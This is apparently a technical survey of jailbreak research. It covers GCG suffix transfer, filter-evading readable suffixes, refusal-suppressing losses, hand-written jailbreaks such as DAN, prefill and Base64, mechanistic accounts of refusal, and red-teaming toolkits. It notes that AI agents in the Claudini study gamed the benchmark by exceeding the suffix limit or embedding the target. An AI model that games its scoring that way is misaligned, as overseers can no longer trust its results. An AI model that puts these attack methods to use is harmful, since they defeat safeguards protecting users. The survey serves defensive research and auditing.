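Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why the suffixes worked best on GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues point out that in research on images, attacks transfer much better between a model and one trained to imitate it than between unrelated models. They also found that success on closed models rose during the first half of a search and then fell, while the loss on the open models kept improving or levelled off. The later steps were fitting the suffix to peculiarities of the open models.

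Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied transfer on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG 100 times, with different random choices, on each of 100 harmful requests, giving 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models. Transfer was very uneven. Some requests could be jailbroken with many different suffixes, some suffixes worked on many requests, and some failed on the request they were made for yet worked on others. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes from Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2.

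To explain the pattern, Ball and colleagues used the *refusal direction*, which earlier researchers had found in models' hidden states. To compute it, average the hidden states $\mathbf{a}$ that a model produces at the end of harmful requests, and subtract the average for harmless ones:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding this vector to the hidden states makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. The dot product of a request's hidden state with $\mathbf{v}$ measures how strongly the request points towards refusal. A suffix's *push* is how much it lowers that number. If a request scores 8 alone and 3 with the suffix, the push is 5.

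Suffixes were more likely to transfer when the request scored low to begin with and the suffix had a large push. Changes in other directions mattered less, and their effect varied between models. How similar two requests were in topic explained at most about 5% of the variation. These are correlations across a large sample, but the team also found that suffixes transferred better when the search was altered to account for these factors.

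On newer models, suffixes seem to transfer only within a model family. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) ran GCG on Qwen3-4B and tested the resulting suffixes on seven other models. The task was *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so the suffixes didn't have to overcome a refusal. On task pairs where the search had succeeded on Qwen3-4B, the suffixes worked about 25–36% of the time on other Qwen models, even one with 235 billion parameters, but largely failed on models outside the family. Developers can also block transfer deliberately with a modest change to a model. In *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence, suffixes from three base models had no success on specially adapted versions of the same models.

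When a suffix found on another model fails, that is very weak evidence that the model under test isn't withholding anything, so an auditor needs to run the search on that model or a closely related one.

### Perplexity filters and readable suffixes

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, with fragments of words, code and punctuation run together, but some contain hints of meaning. Zou and colleagues found one that included a request to restate the first sentence with "Sure". That is close to the search's target, although the method doesn't select for meaning.

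Gibberish is easy to detect. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a language model finds a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

If every token had a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity would be 100. A filter computes the perplexity of each incoming prompt and sets aside any above a threshold.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, built such a filter from over 20,000 ordinary user prompts, whose median perplexity was 126. They set the threshold at 884, at which the filter wrongly flagged one ordinary prompt in ten. GCG's suffixes for Vicuna had an average perplexity of 287,884. These suffixes worked on 96.4% of new instructions without the filter and on none with it.

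Adding a perplexity penalty to GCG helped only a little, with a 21.1% success rate after filtering. GCG edits a fixed-length suffix in any order, and changing an early word can make everything after it nonsensical. Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN generates tokens from left to right, as a language model does, without revising finished ones.

For each new token, it first makes a shortlist. Every vocabulary entry $w$ gets a score with two parts, the gradient's estimate of how much $w$ would help the target, and the log-probability that the model itself gives to $w$ as the next word:

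$$\text{score}(w) = w_1\cdot\text{gradient}(w) + \log p(w\mid\text{text so far})$$

The program then tests the shortlisted tokens exactly, replacing the gradient estimate with the real log-probability of the target and using a second weight, $w_2$:

$$r(w) = w_2\log p(\text{target}\mid\text{text with } w) + \log p(w\mid\text{text so far})$$

It picks a token at random, favoring those with high $r$. It repeats both stages at the same position until the top-ranked token comes up twice, then moves on to the next position. Zhu and colleagues set $w_1$ to 3 and $w_2$ to 100. GCG with a perplexity penalty accounts for readability only in the exact tests, and by then the shortlist may contain no readable tokens.

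Simply adding the two terms has the useful side effect that the target term mostly influences the search where English leaves a choice of words. After "The weather today is", many words are about equally likely, so the target term decides between them. After "New York Stock Ex", almost the only readable continuation is "change", and its log-probability is so far above the rest that the target term rarely changes the result.

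AutoDAN's suffixes for Vicuna had an average perplexity of 12, far below that of ordinary prompts, and succeeded 88.0% of the time with or without the filter. When the search used only one instruction, they also generalised better than GCG's, working on 77.6% of new instructions compared with 44.0%. Zhu and colleagues counted success by looking for stock refusal phrases. They checked this measure on Vicuna and found that it overstated success by about 10%. They also adapted AutoDAN to extract system prompts.

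Low perplexity matters less for research on what models know, because someone who runs a model on their own machine has no filter to pass. Readable suffixes are still useful because a person can see how they change the request, including changes that could make the answer less reliable. Some of AutoDAN's suffixes set the request in an imaginary city or a work of fiction, although the search had no hand-written jailbreaks to copy. A model that answers within a fictional frame may be inventing its answer, so that answer needs more checking than a reply to a plain question.

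### Changing what the search optimises

The standard loss treats every token of the target alike. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, argue that this wastes effort, because some tokens are already likely and others are where the model resists. Their method, ATLA, gives each token's loss $L_i$ a weight that grows with the loss itself:

$$\mathcal{L}^{e} = \sum_i w_i L_i,\qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(L_i/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(L_j/\alpha)}$$

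For a target of three tokens with losses of 3, 1 and 0, the plain average loss is 1.33. With $\alpha$ set to 1, the weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the weighted loss is about 2.65, nearly all of it from the first token. The search therefore gains most by lowering that token's loss. In practice, the heavily weighted tokens, such as "Sure" and "Step", were mostly related to format and had little to do with the particular question. This is why a suffix trained on one question can carry over to others.

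ATLA's version for jailbreaks adds a second term that lowers the probability of the word "I" throughout the reply, since most refusals contain it ("I apologize", "I cannot"). In Wang and Qi's own runs on Llama-2, ATLA succeeded on 99.5% of requests and GCG on 66.0%. On Vicuna, both were above 99%. ATLA needed an average of 41 queries on Llama-2 and GCG needed 534, but GCG's average counts every failure as the maximum of 1,000. When it succeeded, GCG needed about 290. The loss may not be the only difference between the two methods, because Wang and Qi had a language model write ATLA's targets and made them longer than GCG's usual opening.

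Other researchers have made similar changes. According to *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), DSN also adds a term that suppresses refusals, and I-GCG changes the target's wording, the starting suffix and the number of tokens it updates at once. SlotGCG searches for better places to insert the tokens than the end of the request.

Suppressing refusals has a drawback when the aim is to learn what a model knows. "I don't know" begins with the same word as "I cannot help with that", so a search that penalises "I" makes both less likely and pushes a model that has never learned a fact towards making one up. This is a minor nuisance for an attacker, but it deprives an auditor of one of the few signs that the model lacks the knowledge.

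### Making the search cheaper, or doing without gradients

Nearly all of GCG's computation goes to testing candidates. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. This alone would save very little at the 2023 settings, because each step needs 512 forward runs for the candidates, and the backward run that produces a gradient takes, by a common estimate, about as much computation as two forward runs. A predicted gradient helps more when the batch of candidates is small.

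Another way to reduce computation is to test fewer candidates. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) returns to GBDA's idea with Soft-GCG, which adjusts a blend of tokens at each position and narrows it to real tokens by the end. AmpleGCG trains a generator on suffixes that GCG has already found, which spreads the computation over many requests. *Breadth Beats Depth* keeps GCG's basic step but runs several short searches and continues only from selected results, so that one bad start doesn't use up all the available computation.

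Several methods don't need gradients, so they can run with only black-box access. Best-of-N sampling tries many random alterations of a prompt and keeps whichever works. Random search changes suffix tokens at random and keeps a change if it makes the desired first word of the reply more likely, so it needs a system that reports probabilities. PAIR and its extension TAP use a second language model to write a prompt in ordinary language and revise it based on the target model's replies. On Vicuna, PAIR and TAP had success rates of 100% and 98%, about the same as GCG. On Llama-2, their rates were only 10% and 4%, according to figures Wang and Qi collected from the original papers.

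### Comparing the optimisers, and letting AI agents design them

Papers on new methods usually compare them with GCG at its default settings, using requests and rules for success that vary from paper to paper. *Claudini* (2026) tested 33 published methods under the same conditions. The task was to make a model output ten tokens chosen at random, using a 15-token suffix and a fixed amount of computing. Random targets have no meaning for a method to exploit, so the test measures only how well the method searches. The figures below are average losses over five models, and lower is better.

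| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Best agent-designed methods | 1.85 |
| I-GCG, after automatic tuning | 2.51 |
| GCG, after automatic tuning | 3.26 |
| I-GCG | 3.43 |
| GCG | 4.43 |
| ARCA | 7.11 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 |

GCG still beats AutoPrompt on newer models and when compute is measured in arithmetic operations, which makes the 2023 result more convincing. Its lead over ARCA is less consistent, since ARCA did better on both Gemma models. Tuning an existing method matters about as much as inventing a new one, since tuned GCG beat untuned I-GCG and matched TAO, one of the best untuned newer methods.

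The four gradient-free methods scored between 10.51 and 15.73, which suggests that forcing exact text is very hard without gradients. The scores aren't a fair measure of the methods' value as jailbreaks, because the researchers removed every component specific to overcoming refusals, and some of the methods depend on such components.

AI agents designed the methods in the top row. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and scores of the 33 methods and let it propose, program and test new ones in a loop. It made progress mostly by combining parts of published methods and tuning them, and the paper reports no fundamentally new algorithm. The agent's best loss on the training targets was 0.12 when it started with all 33 methods and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. The agent's methods also outperformed older ones against two models hardened against attack, but on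 Llama-2-7B its two best methods did no better than ordinary GCG.

The agents also found ways to lower the loss without improving the search. In one run, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and tried one random start after another. GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix was longer than the target, so it put the target in the starting suffix for the model to repeat. The researchers excluded that method from the main comparison. It had the lowest loss of any agent's method on Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.04 on unseen targets, even though the model can't have known any of those random strings in advance.

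## How do hand-written jailbreaks compare, and why do both kinds work?

People were jailbreaking chatbots by hand before GCG existed. They wrote prompts in ordinary language, tried them in a chat window and posted the ones that worked. Without gradients to guide them, they guessed at what would change the model's reply, and other users tested and revised their guesses.

### Collecting and sorting the prompts

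Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023 from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly by relying on users' tags. Three people independently classified a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% posted only one, and 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The average jailbreak had 555 tokens, about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary prompt.

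Shen and colleagues sorted the collection by measuring how many characters they would have to change to turn one prompt into another. They linked prompts that were similar enough and ran an algorithm that finds clusters in a network. This gave 131 clusters, about 91% of which had fewer than nine prompts. One of the largest grew from DAN ("do anything now"), a prompt for ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual rules. Because the method compares wording, it can put two prompts that use the same trick in different clusters. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) also classified existing prompts and studied how 92 people with varied expertise wrote new ones.

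Sorting by technique is more useful for elicitation. Take again the chatbot whose developer trained it never to name Australia's capital. Someone could try to get the name in several ways:

- *Role-play* gives the model a character or story in which naming the capital would be normal, such as a geography lesson in a play.
- *Encoding* disguises the request, for example by writing it in Morse code.
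- *Translation* puts the request in a language that the refusal training may have covered thinly.
- *Many-shot prompting* places many worked examples before the request, such as other countries with their capitals, so that another direct answer is the natural continuation.
- *Prefill* starts the model's reply with "The capital of Australia is" and lets the model finish it.

These techniques affect the reliability of the answer in different ways. After fifty capitals in its prompt, a model will probably name a city whether or not it has learned the right one, and the prefill has the same effect. Role-play encourages made-up answers. Encoding and translation affect the content of the answer less, but the model may misinterpret the request.

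Some popular prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection order the model to make up an answer if it doesn't know one. A reply to such a prompt is almost worthless as evidence of what the model knows unless someone can check it independently.

The researchers also asked the questions directly, without a jailbreak. The questions covered topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, but GPT-3.5 answered 41% of them. On some topics, such as political lobbying, it answered less often with the jailbreaks than without them. A model may therefore answer questions that a policy forbids, so a test of elicitation has to start by asking directly.

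### Two weaknesses in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. In *prefix injection*, for example, the user asks the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model's training favors following it. After such a phrase, a refusal would be unlikely in ordinary text.

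The second explanation is *mismatched generalisation*. A model's original training text is much more varied than the examples used for safety training. A model may learn to read Base64 from the web without seeing a Base64 request refused during training. It can then interpret such a request but doesn't apply the refusal it learned for plain English.

Wei and colleagues tested the first explanation, competing objectives, by changing one part of a prompt at a time. They used 32 requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. On GPT-4, prefix injection worked for 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was only "Hello!" and 3% when they asked directly. Instructions that ruled out common refusal phrases worked for 25%, and the same instructions reversed worked for none. These results fit the explanation, but the sample is small, and the difference between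 22% and 6% is seven successes against two.

The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing models. GPT-4 could read Base64, and encoded requests got past its refusals 34% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read it, and the rate was 3%, with 91% of its replies too unclear to classify. The attack therefore worked far more often on the model that could read Base64, as the explanation predicts. The companies hadn't published their safety training data, so nobody outside could check whether it lacked Base64. Wei and colleagues describe their confirmation as indirect.

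Training a model against one kind of jailbreak can make it refuse very broadly. Claude v1.3 refused every request that used role-play, even a harmless control, but remained vulnerable to other techniques. A model that refuses a role-play prompt may therefore be reacting to the role-play, in which case the refusal is not evidence about the requested content.

Later work keeps both explanations but treats them as incomplete. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model can resist one at a time.

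### What each borrowed from the other

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin with an affirmative reply, a target taken from manual jailbreaks. Prefix injection requests the same kind of opening in plain words. Similarly, some search methods penalise the word "I", while some hand-written prompts tell the model not to apologise or say "cannot".

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Chaos*, used a language model to translate garbled suffixes into readable prompts, which transferred to other models better than the originals. One of their suffixes contained a request to explain Scotland, and the model replied that it would do so after dealing with the main request. They suggest that the harmless second topic may have drawn the model's attention away from the main request, although they didn't isolate that effect.

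The overlap suggests that people and search programs exploit some of the same weaknesses. Researchers have looked at what happens inside the model to identify them.

### The refusal direction

Ball and colleagues studied transfer using the refusal direction from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and at several positions after the request. They kept the direction that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other behavior least.

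To test whether the model needs this direction to refuse, they erased it. If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the direction scaled to length one, each hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ becomes

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

In two dimensions, suppose $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\mathbf{x} = (5, 0)$. Their dot product is 3, so the program subtracts $3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4)$ and leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$. The new state has a dot product of zero with $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and its component at right angles to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is unchanged.

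The models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers erased the direction at every layer and position. When the researchers added the direction instead, one model refused even to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

Erasing the refusal direction left most of the models' knowledge intact. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 79.9% before. This is good evidence that refusal and knowledge are largely separate in these models. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. The drop is a reason to check any facts recovered this way, even when general ability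 is unaffected.

Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix on their smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests unchanged, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The model's hidden states pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the unchanged requests and for those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, the hidden states looked much like those for harmless requests. The result is clear, but it covers only one suffix on one small model.

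More recent work disputes the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that later studies found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals on safety grounds were more like one another than like refusals that cite a lack of ability or an unclear request. Yet adding any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. One direction may therefore be enough to change a model's behavior without fully explaining how the model refuses.

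What the direction represents is also uncertain. Arditi and colleagues say it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. *Minionese* cites evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can stop the refusal while the hidden states still mark the request as harmful.

### Safety training that stops after a few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer a second explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, where they argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

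"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of a set of 330 harmful requests. In the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, 68.6% of replies were harmful. When each reply was made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. A model can therefore appear safe just by learning to start with a refusal, because the rest of the reply follows from ordinary language patterns.

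To see whether trained models rely on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version as both read the same harmful answer. At each token, they computed the *KL divergence*, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{w} p_{\text{chat}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(w)}{p_{\text{base}}(w)}$$

Suppose only two words could come next. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. If both models give the same probabilities, it is zero. In the experiment, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the chat model continued harmful text much as the base model would.

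Prefill works because it supplies the unlikely part of the answer. In the Australia example, suppose the chatbot gives the opening "The capital is" a probability of 0.001, and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 after that opening. The full answer has a probability of only 0.0009, so it almost never appears. When the opening is prefilled, the probability of "Canberra" is 0.9. In Qi and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer led to a harmful continuation 42.1% of the time, and prefilling 40 tokens raised this to 57.0%.

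They offer a plausible reason for the pattern. People who write training examples don't normally begin a harmful answer and then change their minds. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's own replies, rarely supplies such examples either, because once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it seldom produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

Qi and colleagues tested the account by fine-tuning the model on 256 examples, many of which start with part of a harmful answer and switch abruptly to a refusal. The success rate of a five-token prefill fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. These results support the account well for prefill but less well for GCG. GCG still worked on about a fifth of requests, so its suffixes probably do more than produce an agreeable opening.

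Two later papers show that the effects of safety training can extend further into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally introduce the model's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. The hidden states at those markers distinguished harmful from harmless text, and did so more clearly the further the answer had gone, so the model still had a signal of harm that its ordinary output didn't use. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the request before deciding how to respond, which spread the effects of training across that assessment.

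### How suffixes capture attention

These models are transformers, which use units called *attention heads* to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Arditi and colleagues looked at the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally drew on the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they drew mainly on the suffix.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each optimised on one request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests. They focused on the *chat-template tokens*, which the software places between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply.

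First, they blocked attention from the suffix to these template tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, and nearly all of the jailbreaks then failed. Blocking the suffix's other connections had much less effect. Next, they took 300 pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same request and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attempt into the failed one. Most of the failures became successes. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that the suffix acts mainly through these few tokens, before the model has written anything.

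To measure how much the suffix controls the last template token, Ben-Tov and colleagues split that token's attention output $\mathbf{y}$ into contributions from each part of the prompt. If $\mathbf{y}_s$ is the contribution of part $s$, its *dominance* is

$$D_s = \frac{\mathbf{y}_s\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert^2}$$

The scores add up to one. For example, if the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$ and the request contributes $(1, -1)$, the total is $(4, 0)$. The suffix's dominance is $12/16 = 0.75$ and the request's is $4/16 = 0.25$.

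GCG suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times as high as those of any other kind of added text, including a hand-written jailbreak that pushes the model to agree. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance. So GCG suffixes take over the model's processing more than the hand-written jailbreak does, although both kinds can produce the same agreeable opening.

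When Ben-Tov and colleagues prefilled the agreeable opening, blocking the connection from the suffix to the template tokens still made most of the jailbreaks fail. Prefilling also worked better with a GCG suffix than with a meaningless row of exclamation marks. These results conflict with a simple reading of Qi and colleagues' account, in which a suffix only has to produce the agreeable opening.

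### Suffixes that carry ordinary features

The attention experiments show that a suffix can dominate the model's processing, but they don't show what the suffix conveys. *Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that it may convey an ordinary feature of text, such as a response format.

Researchers had a model rewrite answers to harmless questions either as poems or as point-by-point lists. For each style, they searched for a suffix that would make a model answer any question that way. They used no harmful requests in the search. On Llama-2-7B, both suffixes produced the intended style on 87–88% of new harmless questions. When the researchers added them to harmful requests, the list suffix overcame refusal 67.8% of the time and the poem suffix never did.

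The poem result is a control, showing that a strong influence on style isn't enough to stop this model from refusing. The results probably differ because a refusal can easily be written in verse but rarely begins with a numbered point. That would fit Qi and colleagues' account, since a list changes the opening words. The poem suffix also worked on Mistral-7B, which refuses less firmly.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the model's final hidden state for a request plus suffix with its states for each part alone. They used suffixes made of free embeddings, which don't have to match real tokens. With the poem suffix, the combined state correlated more closely with the request (0.95) than with the suffix (0.54). With the list suffix, it correlated more closely with the suffix (0.78) than with the request (0.47). This agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that a successful suffix outweighs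 the request.

When Zhao and colleagues instead trained suffixes on harmful questions and answers, some of the suffixes also gave harmless answers a recognisable style, such as that of a BASIC program. Others had no visible effect on style, so the feature account explains only part of what suffixes do.

A prompt's format can weaken refusal without any search. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that refusal weakens when a model must answer hazardous-knowledge questions from WMDP with the letter of a multiple-choice option. A multiple-choice test may therefore reveal information that a model withheld when asked an open question, although the model could also guess the correct letter.

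### Do these explanations extend to unlearned content?

In all of these accounts, much of the decision to refuse happens around the end of the prompt and the start of the reply. A suffix that captures attention there could also weaken the refusal direction and change the first words, so the findings may describe stages of one process. The accounts differ more on how much refusal depends on a single direction and whether the opening words decide the outcome.

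All these experiments studied refusal. Unlearning may remove the content that a refusing model would withhold, so the predictions that follow are inferences from the explanations above, not experimental results.

If unlearning has only taught the model to decline, erasing a refusal direction should restore the answer. But a direction computed from harmful requests may be the wrong one, because models seem to represent "I won't" and "I can't" differently. If the unlearned model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, erasing its refusal direction should make little difference.

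An affirmative opening should also help little, since the model is already willing to answer. Prefilling part of the original answer is more promising. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of a whole answer, but they could do this mainly by making its first few tokens less likely, leaving the later ones intact. If so, supplying the first words should restore the rest. But the researcher would need to know how the answer begins and check that the opening didn't reveal the rest.

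The attention account makes no clear prediction. RMU disturbs the hidden states on text about the removed topic, so a suffix that reduces the influence of the request might also reduce the disturbance. But the request also determines which fact the model should supply. If the suffix weakens the influence of the words "capital" and "Australia" too much, the model may answer a different question.

Mismatched generalisation is the strongest reason to expect some unlearned content to come back. A developer who removes a fact using English questions and answers may leave it accessible in another language or format. A search with the standard affirmative target might not find this gap, but a person could try a translation.

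### People and automated search

Arditi and colleagues' paper compares hand-written prompts with GCG on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. "Shared suffix" means one suffix for all requests, and "individual suffix" means a new search for each. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model | Asked directly | Hand-written | GCG, shared suffix | GCG, individual suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
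| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 20.0 | 34.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 28.4 | 73.3 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 31.5 | 75.5 | 83.5 |

GCG did much better than the hand-written prompts on all four models, and the hand-written prompts barely worked on Llama-2. But the test applied ready-made prompts to every request, so it doesn't measure what a person could achieve by reading each reply and revising. The hand-written prompts had also often been written for ChatGPT. In Wei and colleagues' tests, choosing the best of 28 prompts for each request worked far better than using any simple one throughout. The models in the table are also old, so it is a poor guide to success rates on current ones.

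Searching for suffixes with GCG takes a lot of compute because it tests many candidates for each one, and the results vary widely. Most of Ben-Tov and colleagues' suffixes worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, while the best worked on 20–60%, so one search may not be enough. Zhao and colleagues generated 1,000 GCG suffixes and picked the best, which worked on 76.7% of AdvBench requests with Llama-2-7B. Once someone has written a jailbreak by hand, trying it takes a single query and no access to the weights. Much of the effort behind it is the time that many users spent developing it.

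Hand-written prompts are easier to read, and an auditor can revise one for a specific purpose, for example by deleting an instruction to invent answers and keeping the rest. But a prompt of several hundred tokens leaves more room for hints, fictional premises and demands that affect the answer. A GCG suffix might have only 20 tokens, but its effect on the answer is hard to judge by reading it. An auditor would have to test it on questions whose answers the model is known not to have.

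## Which software libraries run these methods?

Testing a suffix properly takes many runs on several models, and few researchers write the code from scratch. Some packages search for new suffixes, while others mainly send ready-made prompts to a model and score its replies. OpenUnlearning trains models to forget certain information and tests whether they have.

### The main packages

Zou and colleagues published their GCG code as llm-attacks. It can optimise a suffix for one request or many, and test transfer. It is awkward to use on current models. According to SourcePulse's *llm-attacks by llm-attacks*, a third-party summary, it supports only models based on LLaMA or Pythia, and may go wrong on others without an error message.

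In July 2024, Gray Swan, a company whose founding team includes some of GCG's inventors, announced a simpler version, *nanoGCG* (2024). The llm-attacks page, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *LLM Attacks*, has pointed to it since August 2024. By default, *nanoGCG* runs the original algorithm. Users can also have it swap several tokens at once, or have a small model screen the candidates first, which made it up to 2.9 times as fast in Gray Swan's tests. It takes one conversation and one target at a time, so anyone who wants a single suffix for many requests needs different code.

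NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* sends a model sets of prompts, called probes, and passes the replies to detectors that look for failures. The probes include versions of the DAN jailbreak, encoded requests and attempts to make a model repeat its training data. The reference pages for garak list three suffix probes. Only one is on by default, and it attaches 13 stored GCG suffixes to two harmful requests. These suffixes work only if they transfer to the model under test, so resisting all 13 is weak evidence of robustness. Users can switch on the other two, which generate new suffixes with GCG or with BEAST, a beam-search method.

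*PyRIT*, from Microsoft's AI Red Team, is a broader toolkit with a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a Python framework. It connects to most commercial model services. Its attacks include TAP and Crescendo, which leads a model towards a forbidden topic over several turns. It can also generate GCG suffixes as a separate job on Microsoft's cloud, as described in Microsoft's *Auxiliary Attacks*.

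Researchers at the Technical University of Munich built *AdversariaLLM* (2025) to compare attacks on open models. It has twelve attacks and a baseline that asks the question directly. Its AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates prompts, and is unrelated to Zhu and colleagues' left-to-right method of the same name. AdversariaLLM also includes the requests from HarmBench and the 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. HarmBench has its own code for running attacks, and JailbreakBench stores the settings of each run so that others can repeat it.

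Neither AdversariaLLM's attacks nor garak's suffix probes include AutoPrompt. nanoGCG is a poor substitute because, unlike AutoPrompt, it doesn't fit the same tokens to many facts at once.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) brought together unlearning methods, datasets and tests that had been scattered across separate projects. The first version of the paper listed nine unlearning methods, and the conference presentation listed 13. The library's stress tests retrain the unlearned model, reduce its numerical precision or examine its hidden states, but they don't search for prompts.

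In the table below, the release dates for garak and PyRIT come from Rubinlake's *Garak* and *PyRIT*, two entries in a consultancy's software guide. The nanoGCG date comes from DepScope's *nanogcg*, a package listing. "Weights" means white-box access, and "queries" means black-box access is enough.

| Package | Maintainer | Latest version | Access | Methods | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llm-attacks | Zou and colleagues | Research code, 2023 | Weights | GCG for one or many requests, transfer tests | New |
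| nanoGCG | Gray Swan | 0.3.0, February 2025 | Weights | GCG and variants | New |
| garak | NVIDIA | 0.17.0, September 2026 | Queries; weights for new GCG suffixes | Hand-written jailbreaks, encodings, GCG, BEAST | Mostly stored |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 1.2.1, 2026 | Queries; weights for new GCG suffixes | TAP, Crescendo, prompt conversions, GCG | Both |
| AdversariaLLM | Technical University of Munich | Research code, 2025 | Weights | Twelve attacks, including GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N | Both |
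| OpenUnlearning | Dorna and colleagues | Public since March 2025 | Weights | Unlearning methods and tests | Fixed questions |

### From jailbreak tests to recovered facts

Most of these tools were built to test whether a model stops refusing. In PyRIT's GCG example, a second model judges whether the reply is a refusal, and any reply it doesn't judge to be a refusal counts as a success. For the chatbot trained never to name Australia's capital, the wrong answer "Sydney" would count as much as "Canberra", and an irrelevant reply might count too.

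garak has a dummy model for testing that always returns an empty reply. NVIDIA's documentation warns that it will fail any test where the model has to dispute a false claim. In other words, a program that knows nothing can show up as vulnerable.

Anyone trying to recover withheld content needs a target string suited to the question, a reference answer to check replies against, and a control model that never learned the fact.

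Some packages make it easy to set a custom target. nanoGCG accepts any target, and garak's GCG probe accepts either a request and a target or a file with a column for each. AdversariaLLM comes with harmful requests and with harmless ones that look harmful, so a user would have to add a dataset of ordinary facts, which its design allows.

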